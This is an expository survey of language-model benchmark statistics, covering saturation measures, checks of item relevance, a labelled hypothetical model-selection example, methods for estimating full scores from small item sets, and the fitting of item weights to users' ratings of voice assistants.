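Agent benchmarks, which test models on tasks with several steps, seem to agree less consistently. Patel and colleagues cite correlations from 0.32 to 0.85 among six such benchmarks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which covers the agent competition described earlier, concludes that public scores for execution tasks are "essentially uninformative" about hidden scores, but 13 entries are too few to establish this.

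Public and hidden rankings agreed better for planning tasks. But Patel and colleagues report that hidden scores on these tasks were 11.3 points lower than public ones on average, so a model's public score may overstate how well it will do on new tasks. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, which left many ties in the ranking.

An average score can also hide differences that users would notice. In one test that Patel and colleagues describe, a model answered 40 industrial maintenance questions with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised the clarity score from 61% to 92% but did not change scores for finding the right data, and answers took 21.5% longer. A buyer who cares about clear explanations would learn more from the separate scores than from their average.

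### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer tell them apart and seem to have reached its ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language benchmarks. They compared the gap between the highest score s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅ with its estimated standard error:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}
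saturation = exp{−[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]²}

Here n is the number of items. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That share depends on an unusual choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error with √n in place of the usual n, the number of items, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark with 400 items and scores of 94% and 90%, their formula gives a standard error of 8.6 points and a saturation of 0.80. The usual formula gives 1.9 points and a saturation of only 0.01, because the 4-point gap is then about twice the standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of the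 benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only four benchmarks had private questions. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors.

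A saturated benchmark can still be accurate. If every candidate scores 95% on a good test of basic arithmetic, the buyer learns that all of them can do basic arithmetic but needs another test to choose between them.

### Checking whether the items match the intended use

A benchmark's name can describe its items poorly. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that helps buyers check what a benchmark's items cover. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few example questions about it. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 collections, and an automated judge removes any that are clearly off topic.

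Diddee and colleagues used it to see how well existing benchmarks cover different versions of the same skill. For each programming language, the table shows how many of the retrieved items the judge considered fully relevant.

| Request | Relevant items |
|---|---|
| Write a function in Python | 87% |
| Write a function in C++ | 74% |
| Write a function in Rust | 48% |
| Write a function in JavaScript | 35% |
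| Write a function in Java | 29% |
| Write a function in Go | 10% |

A company that programs in Go should therefore be careful about relying on a general coding score. A simple keyword search showed similar differences, so the search method is probably not the main cause. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the judge. Ten specialists checked a sample of the judge's decisions from other searches, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at only 0.15 to 0.50, depending on the type of request.

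Items on the same topic can test different things. For "solving puzzles", BenchBrowser found both a logic question about coloured objects on a desk and a request for advice from someone new to crosswords. In another test, Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on answering multiple-choice questions about Hinduism and on completing passages about it. Some of the best models on the questions were among the worst on the passages. A ranking of eight models is imprecise, but the example shows why buyers should look at the form of the items and how the benchmark scores them, as well as their topic.

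### A worked choice

Suppose a boiler manufacturer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions and is considering three models, P, Q and R. The figures in this example are invented. The manufacturer first collects past questions and finds that most customers describe a fault in everyday language and want to know whether they can fix it themselves. It then looks for suitable benchmarks and reads 50 randomly chosen items from each.

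| Benchmark | Relevant items out of 50 | Total items | P | Q | R | Correlation with user satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam | 4 | 200 | 92% | 91% | 93% | 0.10 |
| Customer-support tasks | 41 | 50 | 72% | 64% | 70% | Unknown |
| Chat with an automated judge | 29 | 1,000 | 62% | 55% | 54% | 0.60 |

The science exam has few relevant items, and the models' scores on it are too close to rank them. The support tasks are the most relevant, but there are only 50, and the 8-point gap between P and Q has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. On the chat benchmark, P clearly leads Q, by 7 points with a standard error of about 2.2, but Q and R are too close to rank.

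The correlations in the last column come from a study of 15 models of similar strength, so they should not merely reflect general ability. But the 95% interval for 0.60 runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, so the chat benchmark may be anything from a poor guide to a very good one. The manufacturer has some reason to prefer P, but Q costs half as much, so the manufacturer decides to test both on its own customers.

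In the trial, customers ask a question and see an answer from each model in random order, without the models' names. They then choose the one they prefer. If the true share of customers who prefer P is p, the number of votes needed is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when customers have no preference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference.

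| True preference for P | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that automated judges need 617 prompts, which is lower than 780 because it corresponds to a test for a preference in one direction only. A trial with 100 votes can reliably detect only a preference of about 64% or more. The manufacturer should decide in advance how large a preference would justify paying twice as much for P. If it chooses 60%, about 200 votes will be enough.

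These numbers are for independent votes with no ties. If 20% of comparisons are ties, getting 780 decisive votes takes about 975 comparisons. Several votes from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. With m votes per person and a correlation of ρ between votes from the same person, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many votes. For five votes each and a correlation of 0.1, that means about 1,090 votes from 218 people instead of 780 votes from 780 people.

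The manufacturer should also have a technician check a sample of the answers, because customers may prefer a confident answer even if following it would damage the boiler. If both models pass this check and P wins 52% of 780 votes, the 95% interval for P's true share runs from 48.5% to 55.5%. Customers may slightly prefer P, but its true share is very unlikely to be as high as 60%, so the manufacturer can buy Q.

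## Small question sets that reproduce a full benchmark score

Developers can save money by running only some of a benchmark's questions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, for example, but several methods estimate a model's score on all of them from 100 or fewer. Most of these methods use the answers of source models, which have already answered every question, to predict the full score of a target model that has answered only a few.

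### The error of a random sample

The simplest method needs no source models. The developer draws n items at random and uses the model's average score on them. If the model would answer a share p of the whole benchmark correctly, the standard error of this estimate is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 items and 6.5 points with 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The average size of the error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 3.7 points with 100 items and 5.2 with 50.

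Developers often care more about the difference between two models than about either score. Suppose A's true score is 70% and B's is 65%. If each model answers its own random set of 100 items, the difference between their sample scores has a standard error of 6.6 points. Giving both models the same items can reduce this considerably. An item that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference, so the noise comes only from items on which they differ. If A alone is right on a share b of the items and B alone on a share c,

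SE of the difference = √{[b + c − (b − c)²]/n}

With b at 10% and c at 5%, the standard error is 3.8 points, about the same as if each model were tested on its own set of 300 items. The improvement depends on the models finding the same items difficult. If their answers were unrelated, b would be 24.5% and c 19.5%, and the standard error would be 6.6 points again.

Even an error of 3.8 points is too large for reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two models. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting it, a test needs about 460 items if both models answer the same ones, or about 1,370 per model if they answer different ones.

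### Stratified sampling and anchor points

A random sample may contain too many items from an easy subject. Perlitz and colleagues proposed stratified sampling for HELM, which prevents this by drawing equal numbers of items from each subject. If a model scores 90% on one half of a benchmark and 50% on the other, drawing 50 items from each half instead of 100 at random lowers the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.1. If the subjects are equally difficult for the model, stratifying makes no difference.

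Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, grouped items by how models answer them instead of by subject. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the source models on every item and record each model's confidence in the right answer.
2. For each pair of items, calculate how strongly these confidences correlate across the source models.
3. Sort the items into clusters, each around one item that correlates closely with the rest. These central items are the anchor points.
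4. Run the target model on the anchor points only, and weight each result by the size of its cluster.

If cᵢ is the model's confidence in the right answer on anchor i, and its cluster contains Nᵢ of the benchmark's N items, then

score = (N₁c₁ + N₂c₂ + …)/N

Suppose a benchmark has ten items in clusters of five, three and two, and the method records each answer as right or wrong. A target model that gets only the first and third anchors right has an estimated score of 70%, because those anchors represent seven of the ten items. But if it answers the first anchor correctly by luck and misses the other four items in that cluster, its true score may be only 30%.

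Vivek and colleagues tested 87 combinations of models and prompts on six classification benchmarks. With 1 to 30 items, anchor points (items chosen to represent the rest) ranked the models better than random samples did. On one benchmark of 872 items, they used 30 anchor points to predict Falcon-7B's answers to the rest, and 92% of the predictions were right. They warn that the method works only if items correlate the same way for the models being tested as for the models used to choose the anchor points. For example, patterns from the older BERT family did not transfer well to other kinds of model.

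### Item response theory

Designers of school and university tests use item response theory (IRT) to estimate a person's ability from the questions they get right. For language models, the usual version is

P(model m answers item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αᵢθₘ − βᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability. A higher βᵢ makes an item harder, and αᵢ determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If αᵢ and βᵢ are both 2, the chance of success is 12% for a model with an ability of 0, 50% for an ability of 1, and 88% for an ability of 2. When αᵢ is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with the item as the AI model's opponent.

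Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a version with several abilities per model, so that θ and α are lists of numbers. They first estimated α and β for every item from the source models' answers. They then clustered items with similar values and kept one per cluster. Once a target model has answered these n items, the method estimates its ability and predicts its chance of success on each of the others:

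estimated score = (n/N) × average on the n items + [(N − n)/N] × average predicted chance on the rest

This estimator is called p-IRT. Its predictions will be wrong if the IRT formula fits the benchmark badly, so Maia Polo and colleagues also blended p-IRT with a score weighted by cluster size and called the result gp-IRT. With 100 MMLU items, their best method had an average error of 1.9 points for models released in the weeks around New Year 2024. For a model with 70% accuracy, a random sample would need about 370 items to be as precise. Across four collections of benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, which uses an automated judge, they report average errors of about 2% with 100 items per test.

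IRT also shows which items are most useful for measuring ability. With a single ability, the Fisher information from an item, and the standard error of the ability estimate, are

Iᵢ(θ) = αᵢ²P(1 − P)
SE(θ) = 1/√(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

With α at 2, an item that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly has an information value of 1. An item it has a 95% chance of answering correctly has a value of only 0.19, so about five of these provide as much information as one item at 50%.

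Kipnis and colleagues used this in *metabench* (2025), which draws items from several benchmarks. They divided the source models' range of abilities into intervals and chose the most informative item for each, so the set includes easy items for weak models and hard ones for strong models. They then used fitted curves to convert a model's answers into a predicted score. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) that metabench needs many source models and tends to do worse than other methods when it has 50 or fewer.

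*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes another approach, which repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the total standard error across the source models. This avoids choosing many items that are informative only about the same few models.

### Adaptive selection and disagreement

The methods described so far give every target model the same items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) instead chooses items during the test, as some computerised exams do. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item with the most Fisher information at that level. A model that answers correctly therefore tends to get harder items next.

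An adaptive test includes few questions that are far too easy or too hard for the model. But two models may answer different questions, so a developer can't compare them on the same set. Each question also has to be chosen after the previous answer, while a fixed set can run all at once.

DISCO, by Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), selects the items on which source models disagree most. With ten source models, an item they all get right doesn't help rank them, while one that nine get right separates nine pairs of models, and one that five get right separates 25. The average score on the selected items is a poor estimate of the full score, because most of the very easy and very hard items are left out. DISCO therefore trains a predictor to estimate the full score from the models' detailed outputs on the selected items, including the probabilities they give to different answers.

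### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests whether careful question selection is necessary. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using results from 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Each method had access to a target model's answers to only 50 questions.

One of the simplest methods draws the 50 items at random and fits a regression to the source models' results:

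predicted full score = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅₀s₅₀

Here s₁ to s₅₀ are the model's scores on the 50 items. The fit penalises large weights because there may be too few source models to determine 50 weights precisely.

In the first test, a random 75% of models were source models and the other 25% were targets, so the two groups were similar. In the second, the source models were the weakest half and the targets were the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error over all 19 benchmarks, in percentage points, and the percentage change in error compared with averaging a random sample. Zhang and colleagues calculated the percentage change for each benchmark and then averaged these changes, so the results don't exactly match the percentage change in average error.

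| Method | Error, similar models | Change | Error, stronger models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | – | 4.6 | – |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | −37% | 13.6 | +203% |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | −42% | 12.8 | +185% |
| Regression that selects its own items (lasso) | 3.6 | −22% | 16.6 | +281% |
| Joint optimisation of items and weights | 3.0 | −36% | 8.2 | +86% |
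| Matrix completion | 3.7 | −21% | 14.9 | +225% |
| Anchor points, weighted by cluster | 4.9 | +4% | 5.6 | +22% |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | −21% | 13.4 | +211% |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | −25% | 5.1 | +16% |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | −30% | 4.7 | +5% |
| Bias-corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.3 | −30% | 4.0 | −13% |

On similar models, regression on a random sample did better than anchor points or either IRT method. Using the best of 10,000 samples improved the regression only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters much more than choosing the questions.

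The results also support the claims in *tinyBenchmarks*, at least for similar models. With 100 items, gp-IRT had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 for a random sample. On stronger models, however, gp-IRT's error was 3.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample.

On stronger models, the regression methods went from beating a plain random sample to having errors about three times as large. Using more items hardly helped. With 200 items, regression still had an average error of 11.1 points, while the random sample's error had fallen to 2.0.

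In Zhang and colleagues' results for stronger models, a random sample of 100 items had a lower average error than any method with 50. For similar models, a random sample of 100 items had an average error of 3.3 points, while regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9. These averages don't support the paper's statement that random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method even on similar models.

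### Why regression underestimates strong models

Regression does well on similar models partly because it pulls noisy scores towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models average 45%, their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and a sample of 50 items has a standard error of 7. The reliability of the sample scores is 8²/(8² + 7²) = 0.57, so the best simple prediction is

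45 + 0.57 × (sample score − 45)

For models from the same group, this reduces the typical error from 7 points to 5.3. But for a new model that scores 85% on both the sample and the full benchmark, the prediction is about 68%, which is 17 points too low.

Item weights based on the source models' results can also be wrong for stronger models. An item that separates weak models well may not help rank strong ones, because they all get it right. Other items may matter only for models stronger than any source model, and these items cannot be identified from the source models' results.

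Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each target model got the same items right and wrong as the source models, beyond the agreement their overall accuracies would produce by chance. Almost every method had larger errors for target models with less of this agreement. Plain random sampling was the exception because it doesn't use source models.

This makes these methods less useful to a developer testing its best model yet. The second test is somewhat harsher than normal practice, because it leaves out the 20% of models between the two groups. A developer would usually have results for its previous best model and could use them as source data.

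### Correcting the bias

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a method from the statistics of missing data, was the only method that beat random sampling in both tests. It uses source models to predict the target model's score on each item, then corrects the predictions using the target's actual answers.

The method fits a new regression for each target model. The 50 items that the target has answered are the data points, and the source models' scores on each item are the predictors. This gives a predicted score for every item in the benchmark. A first estimate of the full score is the average of all N predictions, which may be too high or too low. The n sampled items show by how much, so

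estimate = average prediction on all N items + (actual average on the sample − average prediction on the sample)

Let S be the target's actual average on the sample, P_sample the average prediction there, and P_rest the average prediction on the other items. The average prediction on all items is

[n × P_sample + (N − n) × P_rest]/N

Substituting this into the estimate gives the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, in a slightly simpler form:

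estimate = S + [(N − n)/N] × (P_rest − P_sample)

The second term corrects the sample score for having drawn easier or harder items than usual.

Suppose a target model answers 35 of 50 sampled items correctly, or 70%, on a benchmark of 1,000 items. The average prediction is 64% for the sampled items and 60% for the other 950, so the sample seems to be 4 points easier than the rest. The estimate is

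70 + 0.95 × (60 − 64) = 66.2%

Now suppose the target is much stronger than the source models, so the predictions are all 20 points too low. They become 44% and 40%, but they still differ by 4 points, so the estimate is still 66.2%. Using the average prediction alone would have given about 40%.

Predictions can also be wrong about which items are hard. If the sample is random and the predictions are fixed in advance, these errors make the AIPW estimate noisier but do not bias it. In practice, the method fits the regression to the same sample, which can introduce a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

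The benefit of AIPW depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual scores on individual items. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance of the estimate by up to a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 could reduce the standard error by up to 29%, and one of 0.5 by up to 13%. These figures are close to the improvements that Zhang and colleagues measured on similar and stronger models. With 200 items, the improvement on stronger models was only 2%. So AIPW is the safer choice for a new leading model, but a developer that can run more random items may gain more by doing so.

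### A reply to the critique

Bowyer and colleagues accept that existing methods fail on stronger models, but argue that many evaluations don't involve such models. During training, for example, a developer may compare dozens of versions that differ only slightly. Bowyer and colleagues also found that item selection can help more than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

Their method, mRMR, looks for items that are informative about the full score without duplicating one another. It starts with the most informative item, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

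I(item, full score) / average I(item, items already chosen)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A second regression method then predicts the full score from results on the chosen items and on pairs of them, since getting two particular items right may be more informative than the two results separately.

The table shows results for seven benchmarks, with 30 source models and 10% of the items. Errors are root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large mistakes than the averages in Zhang and colleagues' study. Kendall's τ compares the predicted and true rankings of the target models.

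| Method | Error, similar models | τ | Error, stronger models | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with regression on pairs | 1.9 | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, same regression | 2.3 | 0.80 | 11.2 | 0.60 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 0.76 |

On similar models, mRMR had a lower error than the best random set with the same regression, so choosing items well helped. But on stronger models, with source models again drawn from the weakest half, it ordered only about 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for a random sample. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the source models from the weakest 70%, which left no gap between source and target models, mRMR's error was still 8.6 points.

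Testing models from a new family reduced accuracy much less than testing models of higher ability. Bowyer and colleagues left out all models from one developer at a time, such as Google or Meta, and mRMR's error on those models was still 1.9 points. A company could therefore use this method to test another developer's model, as long as the source models cover that model's level of ability.

Regression was also unnecessary for ranking similar models. A plain average over the items that mRMR selected gave a τ of 0.82, the same as the regression's prediction. When scores were on a continuous scale, such as measures of summary quality, mRMR was not consistently better than searching through random sets, which matters for benchmarks that use graded ratings instead of right and wrong answers.

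### Predictions from stored answers

All these methods except the plain random sample need source models that have answered the same items, but public records are often incomplete. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection covering 36 benchmarks and 165 models, in which 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

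Their method uses the text of stored answers as well as the scores. It converts questions and answers into embeddings, then compares every answer from one model with every answer from another, giving more weight to pairs of answers to similar questions. Models that answer similarly end up close together on a map. A new model's predicted score is the average score of its five nearest neighbours.

The table shows average errors in percentage points on two collections. To make the test harder, Helm and colleagues excluded all other models made by the target model's developer.

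| Collection | Items answered per task | Sample average | Stored answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM: 18 tasks, 93 models | 1 | 29.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| HELM: 18 tasks, 93 models | 8 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Every Eval Ever: 16 tasks, 45 models | 1 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Every Eval Ever: 16 tasks, 45 models | 8 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Stored answers from known models help most when the new model has answered very few questions. With one item per task, the sample average is nearly useless, but the new model's answers across all tasks show which known models it resembles. With eight items on HELM, the plain sample average was better than stored answers alone, and combining the two was better still.

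Errors of 5 to 7 points are too large for choosing between similar models, but may be small enough for deciding which models to test fully. Helm and colleagues did not separately test models stronger than all those in the collection. The average of five neighbours' scores cannot exceed the highest of them, so the method on its own would probably underestimate such models.

### A 40-task version of an agent benchmark

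Small sets are especially attractive for agent benchmarks, where each task can take many steps. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 240 tasks that test eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and reporting misconduct. They then chose 40 tasks, five for each aspect, by repeatedly adding the task that best reproduced the full score for that aspect.

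Testing on the 40 tasks takes only 17% of the runs that the full benchmark needs. Across 25 configurations of 19 models, the ranking from these tasks had a Kendall's τ of 0.94 with the full ranking, so about 97% of pairs of configurations were in the same order. Scores differed from the full benchmark scores by 2.5 points on average and by 11.1 points in the worst case.

This result is somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues chose the tasks using the same 25 configurations they tested them on. They then chose tasks using half the configurations, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 40 times. The average τ fell to 0.89, compared with 0.88 for random sets with the same number of tasks per aspect. The average error was 3.3 points for chosen tasks and 3.5 for random ones. Almost any balanced set of 40 tasks would therefore have worked about as well. The order is also easy to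 reproduce because the full scores range widely, from 19 to 82.

An average over many random question sets can hide a bad set. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) tried five different sets at each size. The average result could be close to the full score even for the smallest sets, but in all 18 comparisons, results from individual sets varied more as the sets got smaller. A developer that uses a small set should publish its items and periodically check it against the full benchmark.

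Adding tasks to an agent benchmark does not remove every source of error. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, as well as on the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding tasks to agent leaderboards and estimates a limit on how reliable a ranking of models can become with any number of tasks.

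### The target is still the benchmark's own score

All these methods aim to reproduce the full benchmark's score, and none of them uses human ratings. If a small set's errors are unrelated to those ratings, then

r(small set, ratings) = r(full benchmark, ratings) × r(small set, full benchmark)

For the voice assistants that Gan and colleagues studied, the full benchmark average had a correlation of 0.85 with user satisfaction. A small question set with a correlation of 0.98 with that average would have an expected correlation of 0.83 with satisfaction. A small set that reproduced the average perfectly would have the same 0.85 correlation as the full benchmark.

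Across 17 models, Wu and colleagues' full teamwork scores had a correlation of 0.76 with Arena's ratings, with a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.91. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 51.5, yet Flash's Arena rating was 16 points higher. A small question set that perfectly reproduced the teamwork scores would also put Sol 23 points ahead, so it would mislead a buyer who used it to predict how Arena's voters compare the two models.

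Researchers sometimes judge small question sets against the full benchmark because they lack suitable human data. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) planned to compare small sets with arena scores for 12 models, but some of the models had left the public rankings and their old scores could not be reliably recovered. It used the ranking from the full set of items instead, so its results can show how many items are needed to preserve that ranking, but not whether people would agree with it. A small set will predict human judgement better than the full benchmark only by luck or if researchers use human ratings to choose or weight its items.

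## Small question sets fitted to human preferences

Researchers can use human ratings to decide how much each item in a question set counts towards the score. An item gets a large weight if the models people like tend to get it right, and a small or negative weight if they don't. Gan and colleagues did this with the ratings of their seven voice assistants and presented the result, HUMANS, in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Another project, BenchAlign, reweighted items for thousands of text models, but used reward models instead of human ratings.

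### Choosing 50 items from 16,000

Gan and colleagues first chose small sets of items without using ratings. They had results for 18 audio models on 15,964 items in 40 equally weighted tasks, including transcribing speech, answering trivia questions and calling software functions.

They compared ten selection methods. Each test used 12 source models to choose the items and the other six models as targets. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the targets' small-set and full scores, averaged over 300 tests.

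| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by task | 0.559 | 0.856 | 0.959 |
| Random, with regression | 0.544 | 0.791 | 0.940 |
| Best of 1,000 random sets, with regression | 0.619 | 0.803 | 0.937 |
| Items on which models differ most | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.804 |
| Even spread of difficulty | 0.608 | 0.863 | 0.964 |
| Item response theory | 0.486 | 0.864 | 0.960 |
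| Anchor points, grouped by models' scores | 0.797 | 0.907 | 0.952 |
| Anchor points, grouped by meaning | 0.466 | 0.877 | 0.936 |
| Anchor points, grouped by sound | 0.736 | 0.870 | 0.943 |
| Anchor points, grouped by all of these | 0.651 | 0.934 | 0.977 |

The last method groups items by their sound, their meaning, the source models' scores on them, and whether they involve audio input or output. It needed 67 items to reach a correlation of 0.95, compared with 164 for random sampling. With 50 items, it ranked about 90% of pairs of target models correctly, compared with 85% for random sampling.

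Selecting the items on which models differ most was the worst method for building sets of 50 or more items. It ignores the balance between tasks, so most of the selected items may come from just a few tasks.

Regression also did worse than random sampling at 50 items, although it had done well on similar models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 11 methods. The number of source models probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues had at least 62 in that test, while Gan and colleagues had 12 to learn 50 weights from. Gan and colleagues also suspect overfitting, meaning that the weights reflected quirks of the source models that new models didn't share.

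The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors, which regression can reduce by pulling noisy scores towards the average. Pulling all scores in by the same proportion does not change their correlation with the full scores, so part of the advantage found in the earlier study would not show up in this one.

### What participants liked and disliked

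To find out whether these scores matched people's experience, Gan and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States and randomly assigned each an assistant. About 20% of conversations were open chat, 40% followed a scenario such as planning a week of healthy meals, and 40% required the assistant to use simulated software, for example to book travel. The researchers asked participants to be critical and to keep most ratings between 2 and 5 on the six-point scales.

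Five of the seven assistants used the same speech synthesiser because their models could not produce speech. This makes the models easier to compare, but the ratings may not apply to commercial products that use the same models with other voices.

On average, people rated each of the seven assistants higher for speech understanding and lower for naturalness than for overall satisfaction. Written and spoken comments showed a similar pattern. Of the 741 people who commented, 621 mentioned a problem or suggested an improvement. A language model sorted their comments into 25 categories, and a comment could belong to more than one.

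| Complaint | Share of the 621 people |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow responses | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too much detail | 17.2% |
| Misunderstanding what the user wanted | 13.2% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |

Of these comments, 56.7% mentioned robotic speech, stilted conversation or excessive detail. Gan and colleagues also report 78.9%, but that figure adds the three categories together and counts some people more than once.

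A common complaint does not necessarily affect which assistant people prefer. Naturalness correlated least with satisfaction across individual conversations, at 0.63, compared with 0.77 for response quality. GPT-4o-mini drew complaints about robotic speech from 50.6% of its critics, yet it ranked third for satisfaction. GPT-4o-audio-preview had the most complaints about slowness, at 38.6%, but ranked first.

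Verbosity may explain one of the benchmark's errors. Qwen3-Omni had one of the highest benchmark scores but only the fourth-highest satisfaction, and 27.1% of its critics said it gave too much detail. However, GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview had the smallest share of such complaints, at 8.2%, and ranked sixth. Its critics more often mentioned audio glitches and a voice that kept changing.

The 40 tasks cover some of these problems. One measures response time, and five use software to rate how natural a single reply sounds, but none directly measures verbosity or turn-taking. The smallest sets reflect users' concerns even less. In the 10-item sets that used anchor points, about 40% of items tested whether a model could transcribe one speaker among several or identify who was speaking, although few people complained about speech recognition.

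Unweighted small sets did no better than the full benchmark at predicting satisfaction. The 200-item set matched the full benchmark's correlation of 0.85, which has a wide interval because it is based on only seven assistants. In the conversations that used software, the share of steps completed, a direct measure of task success, had a similar correlation with satisfaction (0.87).

### Fitting weights to seven assistants

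Gan and colleagues next tried to improve the prediction by giving each item its own weight. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

y is an assistant's actual satisfaction rating, and ŷ is the rating predicted from its weighted item scores. The first part is the error on the rated assistants. The second part penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of 100 weights would fit six assistants perfectly, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' regression.

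Ridge regression picks one solution, but it cannot create information about 100 separate items from six ratings. Its prediction for a new assistant can also be written as

ŷ = average rating + a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + … + a₆k₆

Here k₁ measures how closely the new assistant's pattern of strong and weak items resembles that of the first rated assistant, relative to the average, and k₂ to k₆ do the same for the other five. The numbers a₁ to a₆ depend on the six ratings and on how much the rated assistants resemble one another. The method therefore predicts that people will like an assistant if its results resemble those of assistants they already like. These predictions can be accurate, but they don't show that people care about the items with the largest weights.

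To test the method, Gan and colleagues left out one assistant at a time and fitted the weights to the other six. They then predicted user satisfaction with all seven and correlated their predictions with the actual ratings. The seven correlations averaged 0.978 with 100 chosen items, 0.965 with 200, and 0.949 with all 15,964. They concluded that a good small set predicts preferences better than the full benchmark.

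These correlations are much too high to show how well the method works on new assistants, because six of the seven predictions in each are for assistants used in the fitting. Suppose a predictor reproduces those six ratings exactly and learns nothing about the seventh, so it simply guesses the average of the six. If the seventh assistant's true rating is d points from the average of all seven, the correlation is

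r = √[1 − 7d²/(6S)]

S, the sum of the seven squared distances from the average, is 1.97 here. For GPT-4o-audio-preview, d is 0.79 and r is 0.80. For Qwen3-Omni, which is almost exactly average, r is nearly 1. The average r across the seven assistants is 0.91.

A predictor with no ability to judge new assistants could thus score 0.91 on this test. The fitted results of 0.949 and 0.978 are better, but they are not comparable to the unweighted benchmark's 0.85, which was not fitted to ratings. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the values are inflated and use them only to compare regressions with each other.

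### Results for unseen pairs

In a fairer test, reported in an appendix to the study, Gan and colleagues fitted the weights to five assistants and checked whether the predictions ranked the other two correctly. They did this for all 21 possible pairs and repeated it with 100 different selections of items. The table shows the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Items | Chosen, unweighted | Chosen, fitted weights | Random, unweighted | Random, fitted weights |
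|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.9% | 79.7% | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 88.2% | 80.2% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 82.8% | 88.3% | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| 200 | 85.0% | 87.8% | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| All 15,964 | 81.0% | 85.7% | – | – |

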